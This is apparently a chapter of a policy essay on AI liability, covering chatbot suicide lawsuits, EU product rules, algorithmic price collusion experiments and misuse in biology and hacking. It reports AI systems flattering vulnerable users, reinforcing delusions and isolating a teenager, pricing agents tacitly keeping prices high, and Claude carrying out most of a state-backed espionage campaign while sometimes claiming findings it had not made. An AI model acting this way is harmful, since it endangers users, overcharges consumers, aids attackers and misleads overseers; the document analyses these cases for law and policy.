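OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the number of weekly users at roughly 800 million, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

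That figure measures exposure and does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's suicidal thoughts. A crisis line would find a far higher share among its callers without having made any of them suicidal. To measure harm, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or who used more and less sycophantic versions of it. The estimate is also rough. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the result considerably, and that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect enough real cases.

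If ChatGPT responded badly to even 1% of the 1.2 million vulnerable users, that would be 12,000 people a week. The true rate is unknown. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated scoring rated 91% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 77% for the version released in August 2025. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the 9% failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The improvement suggests that a safer design was feasible, and a claimant could use that in court. But clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which makes it hard for a judge or regulator to define a good reply precisely.

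### What a claimant must prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this carelessness caused a harm the law compensates. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the thing was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks a warning. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which traces the doctrine in California, explains that judges wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries because the injured were "powerless to protect themselves".

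In practice, design-defect and negligence claims overlap. To show that a design was defective, a claimant often has to point to a safer alternative or argue that the risks outweighed the benefits, and a negligence claimant would use much of the same evidence.

Product liability law is hard to apply to software because it developed around physical goods such as cars and water heaters. A chatbot's output is mostly words, and American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, including in cases where a parent blamed a game for a killing.

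Causation is hard to prove under both kinds of claim. The court asks whether the person would probably have lived if the company had taken proper care or the product had not had the defect. Suicide usually has several causes, and the person may have been in danger long before opening the app.

Statistics alone may not help a family. Suppose that 100 people in some group would die by suicide in a year without a sycophantic chatbot and 150 die with it, and that the chatbot saves nobody. It then causes 50 of the 150 deaths, so the chance that it caused any one family's loss is one in three, but the court requires more than one in two. If the families had no other evidence, all 150 would lose their cases and the company would pay nothing for the 50 deaths. In general, a product that multiplies a risk by r causes a share (r − 1)/r of the harm, which exceeds one half only if r is greater than 2.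 Families do have one advantage over victims of pollution, because they have a written record of the conversations.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, their former employer, which had rehired them and licensed the company's model.

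The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's complaint in its ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). The app had an age rating of 12 and over, many of its characters insisted that they were real people, and Setzer became dependent on it within a few months. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia said she would have kept him off it if she had known the dangers.

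The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway allowed most of the case to continue.

| Defence | The judge's answer | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Users have a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words | The company may rely on its users' rights, but she was not ready to hold that the output was speech | Whether the output is protected speech |
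| The app is a service and therefore not a product | It is a product where the claims concern its design, such as missing age checks, but not where they concern the ideas expressed in it | Whether the design was defective |
| The company owed Setzer no duty | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control | Whether the company was careless and whether this caused the death |
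| Google neither made nor distributed the app | The complaint plausibly described Google as supplying a component and knowingly assisting | Whether Google had done either |

The court rejected the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. It allowed the claims of negligence and product liability, which did not require an intent to hurt anyone, to proceed.

The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, criticises almost all of the ruling. He thinks strings of words are obviously speech, whoever or whatever produces them. He also rejects the distinction between an app's design and its content, because nobody can describe a design defect without describing what the app does. He claims that the US Constitution forbids compulsory age checks online, but this looks weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas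 law that requires them on pornographic websites.

His objection to the line between design and content is strongest against claims about sycophancy. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but a habit of agreeing with the user results from training and is also part of what each reply says. Judge Conway's approach therefore works best for the parts of Garcia's complaint that have least to do with the model's training.

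The case never reached an appeal court, which might have resolved this. Defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Judge Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). On 7 January 2026 the parties told her they had agreed to settle, and she dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reports that the companies were settling five such cases together. The terms were not immediately available, according to ABC 17 News. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Setzer's death.

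### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn parents. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped isolate him. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

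OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Adam broke its terms of service, which prohibit seeking advice about suicide, and that he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

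The defence based on earlier suicidal thoughts is serious because it bears directly on causation, but the defence of misuse is weaker. A manufacturer normally has to allow for foreseeable misuse of its product, even if it has told people not to misuse it. Three weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI said that its testing included checking how its models answered questions about suicide. A company that tests for such questions can hardly say that it did not expect them. "Misuse" here also differs from its usual meaning in debates about AI risk, which is deliberate harm to others.

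As far as public reports show, no court has decided which account of Adam's death is right. A ruling in another case suggests that the law may move slowly. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit continue over the death of a man who had killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had objected that a case about the mother's death was already under way in state court. The judge replied that what caused her death was not necessarily the same question as what caused his, so the two deaths may need separate proof even though they happened on the same day, after the same conversations.

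### The new European rules

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive will remove some of these difficulties. It expressly classes software as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's own servers. Liability is strict and covers death and medically recognised damage to mental health, among other harms. A company cannot avoid liability through its terms of service.

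The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can still rebut these presumptions. It also remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates, a rule that closely fits a case like the GPT-4o release.

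The new rules cover only products that companies put on the market after 9 December, although a substantial update can count as a new product. National laws may also allow a company to escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so European courts may face a similar dispute about design and content. The presumptions may help less in establishing why a particular person died, because much of that difficulty comes from the person's history.

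### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each state filed its own case in its own courts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, and of creating a public nuisance. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, especially for young users, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

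The consumer protection claims avoid the hardest problem in the families' cases, which is proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state can instead try to prove that OpenAI made misleading statements. If it wins, a court order could change the product before someone else is harmed. These suits are therefore the best evidence that existing law can do more than compensate the bereaved. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had already sent AI companies a nonbinding letter demanding better testing and safeguards, as ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported.

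As of mid-October 2026, the eight cases are at the first stage, and no court has tested the allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that no system is perfect and that the company has introduced age-specific protections. OpenAI also said it would work with states on "realistic" AI policies.

The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, a demand that has little to do with teenagers. A state judge in a consumer case would then have to decide whether a frontier model was safe to develop, without technical staff and mainly on the evidence the two sides chose to present. A specialised regulator would be better equipped to decide that.

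### How far liability reaches

Existing law has adapted faster than its critics might have expected. Few legislators in 2022 could have predicted that teenagers would form romantic attachments to chatbots, but courts did not need them to. Judge Conway reasoned from cases about a ride-hailing app and social media, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats her ruling as confirmation that courts will examine the design of AI systems. Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents that an inspector might not think to request. They also affect how companies behave, as when OpenAI introduced several changes to ChatGPT after the Raines sued.

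But those changes came after Adam's death. Garcia's case lasted 15 months and produced one trial judge's ruling on whether it could proceed, and that ruling does not bind other courts. Her settlement may well have been right for her family, but other companies could not learn from it which features of the app were defective or how carefully they should test their own apps.

Chatbot suicide cases only partly meet Shavell's conditions for liability to work, which concern a company's assets, its chance of being sued and its knowledge of the risk. A large developer can pay for an individual death, so limited assets matter much less than they would in a catastrophe, though they may matter for smaller companies. Garcia alleged that the Google deal had left Character Technologies a "shell of a company", which would have made Google's liability important if she had won.

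A bigger problem is that harm may not lead to a lawsuit. Setzer's therapist did not know he was using the app, and a family that never finds the conversations will not sue. A court could raise damages to make up for the missed cases only if somebody knew how many there were.

Companies know much more than any regulator about how people use their chatbots, which favours liability on Shavell's analysis. Yet OpenAI did not know how sycophantic its April update was, because it had not measured it. A regulator could require developers to test for sycophancy before each release and report the results. It would not need to specify how a chatbot should answer every distressed user. The extra cost would probably be small for OpenAI, which said after withdrawing the update that it was adding such tests to its release process. The requirement could be a greater burden for a small company.

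A stricter rule, such as requiring chatbots to end every conversation about suicide, might take away the only place where some people were willing to talk about it. Fear of lawsuits also pushes companies to restrict these conversations. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. Nobody yet knows whether that restriction has protected more teenagers than it has cut off. A single family's lawsuit is unlikely to establish this, but a regulator could require the company to collect the data and let outside researchers study it.

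## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without any agreement

Pricing software can harm people who never find out and so, unlike a family that blames a chatbot for a death, don't know whom to sue. This can happen even when each firm using the software follows ordinary business practice. Such harm is an example of structural risk, in which incentives lead to harm although nobody errs or means harm. Pricing software is a useful test of this risk because economists can calculate the competitive price in a simulated market and measure how far the software's prices depart from it.

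Competition normally keeps prices down, but firms in a cartel agree to keep them high. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to set off a price war.

### Two programs that set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two firms whose products are similar but not identical. Each product costs 1 to make. In every period, both firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. A firm sells less if it charges more than its rival, and if both charge a lot, some customers buy nothing.

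A separate program sets each firm's price. It receives both firms' prices from the previous period and its own firm's profit. It has no information about customer demand, cannot send messages and is not instructed to cooperate.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. A situation is a pair of prices from the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period the program revises the estimate for the price it has just charged:

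new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In an invented example, α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 6.00, the firm earns 0.30 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.89), or about 6.03. The program picks prices at random at first, then does so less often over time, until it nearly always charges the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run once the highest-estimate prices had stayed the same for both programs for 100,000 periods.

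They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

π is the average profit per firm after the programs settle. πN is the profit per firm under competition, when each firm charges the price that maximizes its current profit given its rival's price. πM is the profit per firm if a monopolist controlled both firms. A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means perfect collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reuses this market and gives the competitive and monopoly figures.

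| Outcome | Price | Profit per firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 0.2229 | 0 |
| Typical result with Q-learning | about 1.77 | about 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 0.3375 | 1 |

Δ averaged 85% in the main experiment and ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings. A Δ of 85% means a profit of 0.2229 + 0.85 × 0.1146, or about 0.32, which is 44% more than under competition. Two firms charging the same price would need to charge 1.77 to earn that much. The programs settled on a single shared price in only about a quarter of the runs. In the others, they charged different prices or moved through a short cycle of prices.

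### How the programs respond to a price cut

High prices are normally hard to sustain. If both firms charged 1.92, one could cut its price to about 1.66 and raise its profit for that period from 0.34 to 0.41, while its rival's profit fell to about 0.20. But if the rival responded with a price cut that reduced both firms' profits to the competitive level for even one period, the first firm would lose more than it had gained.

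To test whether the programs had learned such a response, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, then let both run on their own. On average, the other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. For example, the rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the initial cut cost the firm more than it earned. Economists call the rival's response punishment, but the program has no wish to hurt anyone. It lowers its price because its table lists a low price as the most profitable response to a rival's cut.

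Two further tests make it unlikely that the high prices came from a failure to learn that undercutting is profitable. The programs priced more or less competitively when punishing a price cut could not work. The gain fell to 16% when they gave little weight to future profit, and it was also small when they had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a cut.

Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers and very rare with four, though some later experiments found more of it.

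### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing patterns changed abruptly in ways associated with such software. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. Adopters may also differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect profit. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions at company headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

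Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. Better judgment of demand alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors.

In a draft from September 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 9% in markets with competition and by 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. The pattern is more reliable than these early percentages. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, wrote elsewhere that adoption "may have softened competition". The study cannot show how the software worked, because firms rarely disclose this. Some stations' software may have followed fixed rules, such as matching a neighbour's price, instead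 of learning.

The two-station result does not fit the strictest definition of structural risk, because one owner could have prevented the harm by declining the software. But that owner would have had to know about the effect and give up profit to protect strangers. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) lists harmful feedback loops as one of the three main kinds of structural risk, and two programs that react to each other's prices form a small feedback loop.

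### Language models in the same market

Q-learning programs need long training, which is one reason to doubt that shops will use them. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs no extra training, so a shopkeeper can ask it for a price. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta, have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

In the experiment, each of two firms had a separate pricing agent that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In each of 300 periods, the model received the firm's cost, its own sales and profits, and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or price wars, or that the competitor was also a computer.

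The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. The first repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The second pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit was about 0.286 per firm, which is 55% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level (Δ = 0.55). Adding to the second version that earlier profit was better than later profit made almost no difference.

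In February 2026 they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. The average price was 1.79 and the profit was about 0.272, which gives a Δ of 0.43. The effect persisted after two years of progress in AI, though profits were further from the monopoly level than with GPT-4.

The models may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested whether these did. They went back to early periods in the runs, replaced the notes with a sentence advising against a price war, and asked the model for a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.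 Concern about price wars seems to explain part of the high prices, but the effect is small and the test also erased everything else in the notes.

Competition may lower these prices somewhat. When one firm used the first version of the instructions and its rival used the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm using the second earned more. Merchants who experiment with their instructions may therefore move towards versions that produce lower prices.

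Fish and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion with other sellers, and it told them it would not. A careful merchant might ask the same question, believe the answer, and still overcharge customers alongside an equally careful competitor. Neither merchant means any harm, and it is hard to see what either did wrong.

### Doubts about the experiments

Critics of the Q-learning results often begin with how long the programs took to settle, which was about 850,000 periods with typical settings. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) refers to a market where prices change about once an hour. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take 97 years.

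Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They reply that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that firms could train programs in simulation before using them. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, which could still mean years in a real market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms learn much faster, although only in some runs. The language models are a better answer to the problem, since they reached high prices within 300 periods.

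Whether pricing programs collude also depends on the algorithm they use. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), most experiments use Q-learning even though there is no evidence that firms widely use it for pricing, and Q-learning programs that keep exploring enough do not collude. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learning rival instead of colluding with it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which collusion broke down once programs moved from their training environment to the market.

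Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised a deeper objection, which *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises. They attributed the high prices to Q-learning updating only its estimate for the price it has just charged. A program that also estimated what other prices would have earned could discover the benefit of undercutting much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues answer that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. The forced price cuts are evidence for genuine collusion in Calvano and colleagues' own experiment, but they don't show which kind of program firms buy.

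Customers pay the same high price whether or not punishment keeps it up. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that tests that look for punishment can miss some pricing above the competitive level. It also cites the economist Joseph Harrington, who found that when firms buy pricing software from the same vendor, the design most profitable for the vendor raises the industry's profits and leaves consumers worse off. Critics who show that an algorithm is not "really" colluding may therefore have shown very little about whether it harms consumers.

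Real markets are also less stable than simulated ones. When Calvano and colleagues let another firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and many price cuts became profitable. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs. Such changes would make it hard to tell whether a competitor had cut its price because its costs fell or because it was undercutting. The German study best addresses these limits of simulation, because margins rose in real markets with all these complications.

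### How much harm this does

When both firms in the simulated market charge 1.77 instead of 1.47, customers lose about 0.26 per period. Most of that loss, about 0.19, goes to the two firms. The remaining 0.07 goes to no one, because some people no longer buy.

The loss to each customer may be tiny. Suppose a petrol station's margin is 8 cents a litre and rises by 28%. A driver who buys 50 litres then pays €1.12 more. No driver would sue over that or even notice it, but across a million such purchases, drivers pay an extra €1.1 million.

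The harm is also limited, because firms lose money if they raise prices much beyond the monopoly level, and it can end when a new seller arrives or somebody changes the software. Somebody who thinks fears about advanced AI are overblown could accept every result described here. High petrol prices are not evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and the worry about AI developers is the opposite one, that they compete too hard. Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still difficult to assess.

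### Why cartel law struggles

American cartel law generally requires an agreement between competitors. *Learning to Charge More* notes that the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have met this requirement. In one, people who sold posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to apply them. The code made the cartel easier to run, but prosecutors could still point to the agreement.

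Two firms that independently buy Q-learning programs, and don't tell them to collude, have made no agreement and leave no messages for an investigator to find. The harm still traces back to people, as those who call AI a tool would expect, but those people broke no rule. In Shavell's example, liability fails because a firm is too poor to pay for a disaster. Here it fails for a more basic reason, which is that a petrol company that could easily pay may owe nothing without an agreement.

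There are reasons for this gap in the law. Competing firms are entitled to watch each other's prices, and two fuel stations on the same road may charge the same amount because they compete hard. A court would also struggle to design a remedy, since it can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors. Calvano and colleagues say that authorities have been fairly lenient towards tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to achieve. If software makes it easier, that leniency will do more harm.

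Enforcers have begun to expect more of companies. According to Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, said in May 2026 that a company cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. But a company can understand its software perfectly without having made any agreement with its competitors.

### RealPage and the hotel cases

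In the best-known U.S. dispute over pricing software, by contrast, plaintiffs say that competing landlords gave confidential information to RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and that RealPage used it to advise their rivals. The first lawsuit came in October 2022, after press reports about the software, and more than 40 others followed, according to Mondaq's *Weighing The Cost*. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024.

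These claims give a court much more conduct to examine, because landlords chose to hand over their data and plaintiffs can try to prove that each knew its competitors were doing the same. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that 26 property firms settled for $141.8 million in November 2025 without admitting liability. In the same month RealPage, also without admitting liability, accepted a court-appointed monitor and agreed not to market software that uses competitors' sensitive data if the data are less than a year old or relate to active leases. In 2026 the Justice Department proposed a judgment against the landlord Willow Bridge that would restrict the firm's own pricing software as well, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*.

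Two appeal courts reached different results in cases about the same hotel software, largely because of allegations about shared data. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* explains that the judges did not consider independent decisions to use the same software an agreement. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case against Atlantic City hotels. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* says the main difference was that the Atlantic City plaintiffs plausibly alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

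Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* reports that the plaintiffs also alleged the hotels accepted about 90% of the algorithm's recommendations. The Third Circuit stressed that pricing algorithms are not unlawful in themselves, and it made no finding about how this one worked. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) likewise describes a ruling that depended on nonpublic data and shared recommendations.

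Legislators have mostly focused on the same conduct. A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024 would ban pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion through competitors' nonpublic data, and would create an audit tool for enforcers. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) quotes the bill's summary. California, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on algorithmic pricing, and New Jersey passed two in 2026, one of them on rent-setting software. California's law forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, so a case under it still requires proof of the conspiracy.

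Measures like these would do little about two firms that use separate programs and read each other's posted prices. According to PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, courts have been less receptive to claims over the use of public information or a firm's own data, which is the only information the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment used.

### Testing the software

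Regulators can test pricing software under different conditions, which they cannot do with a manager's decisions. Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority could demand a firm's program, run it in a simulation of its industry, force a price cut and see what happened next. This would help protect innocent firms as well as customers, because the authority could check its suspicions before acting on them. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposal for a statistical audit that would use the data the algorithms collect.

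Rules about design look harder to write. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* suggests penalising collusive results during training, but the right penalty depends on the market, and a regulator may not know enough to set it. Rules about the wording of instructions would probably fail, because Fish and colleagues obtained very different prices from two instructions that both looked harmless.

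Testing every shop's software would cost far more than it saved, because most shops have many competitors. The German results suggest starting with markets where two or three sellers have all adopted pricing software. Even there, a test could show only that a program keeps prices high. Legislators would still have to decide whether a firm that has made no agreement with competitors must replace the program.

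## Misuse by outsiders: biology, hacking and the well-meaning developer

Unlike a petrol station, which profits from the harm when its software keeps prices high, a developer usually gains nothing when a stranger uses its model to commit a crime, and may have tried hard to prevent it. Misuse raises the question of whether a public body should supervise a well-meaning developer because of what other people may do with its model.

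The argument that it should has four steps.

1. Some people would do grave harm if it were easier.
2. A capable model makes it easier, over and above what they could do with a search engine and existing software.
3. The threat of punishment will not stop all of them, and compensation cannot undo the worst of what they might do.
4. The developer can reduce the danger, for instance by choosing its customers or blocking dangerous requests, but left to itself it will do too little.

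This argument does not assume that the developer has bad intentions. It does depend on facts, especially how much the models help people who misuse them, and the evidence on that looks quite different for biology than for hacking.

### Punishing the misuser

The rival principle is to punish the misuser and leave the tool alone. The law treats most tools this way. When a burglar uses a crowbar, the police go after the burglar, and everyone else can still buy a crowbar without giving a reason. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional harm by humans, with a direct path from the attacker to the victims. This appears to be the kind of harm that criminal law handles best, because there is a culprit who intended it.

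Punishment prevents a crime only if the criminal expects it and minds it. Suppose a hacker stands to gain $50,000, and prison would be as bad for him as losing $1m. If he has a 10% chance of going to prison, his expected loss is $100,000 and the crime isn't worth it. If the chance is 1%, his expected loss is $10,000 and he goes ahead. A hacker who works for a foreign government may have no chance of going to prison, and someone prepared to die in an attack won't care about the sentence. Longer sentences won't deter either of them. Similarly, in Shavell's analysis of liability, larger damages don't deter a firm that is already bankrupt. Punishment also comes too late to help the victims of a released pathogen.

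The law therefore makes exceptions to the principle for a few tools. Sellers of explosives generally have to check who is buying, although nearly all their customers are honest. Chin lists similar measures against the misuse of AI, including know-your-customer checks, detection of malicious use and better security for the models. Whether a model should be treated like explosives or like a crowbar depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do.

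### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

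| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with AI did slightly worse, by one person. The planners and the forecasters had overestimated both the novices and how much the models would help them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell over the weeks. This is evidence that a chatbot could not, in mid-2025, turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist.

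The trial's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only nine people completed the core tasks. A trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the 6.6% success rate without AI, that is compatible with a true rate for AI users between about 1.6% and 17%.

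Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. On a typical task, AI users were about 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned for. But it fits with how far AI users got through the tasks even when they did not finish, as they were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The most reasonable reading is that the models helped modestly. The trial makes it unlikely that they tripled the average novice's chances on a task, but it cannot rule out that they doubled them.

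Trained biologists, or groups with money and more than eight weeks, may be a greater concern than the average novice, and the trial did not cover them. On the other hand, it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. A 1.4-fold increase hardly matters if almost nobody tries, but it matters a great deal if many people try and one success could kill thousands. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

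Developers have since become more cautious about stronger models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The trial tested novices, so it does not contradict this. But Anthropic set the threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A regulator could require one, though the results would usually be out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the 2025 trial was still running. The regulator would also need to pay for the work or find a neutral funder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the 2025 trial but had no authority over its design.

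### The espionage campaign of 2025

Much of the difficulty in the trial was in manual skill, which a model cannot supply. But hacking is done on a computer, so a model can do the work itself.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent while banning accounts, warning the affected organisations and working with the authorities. It estimated that AI had performed 80–90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important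 decisions.

Outside experts doubted parts of this. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that Dan Tentler, who co-founded the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a similar dispute about how autonomous the operation was. The doubts are reasonable, because Anthropic holds the records and benefits commercially if people think its model is powerful and its security team alert. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were in fact public.

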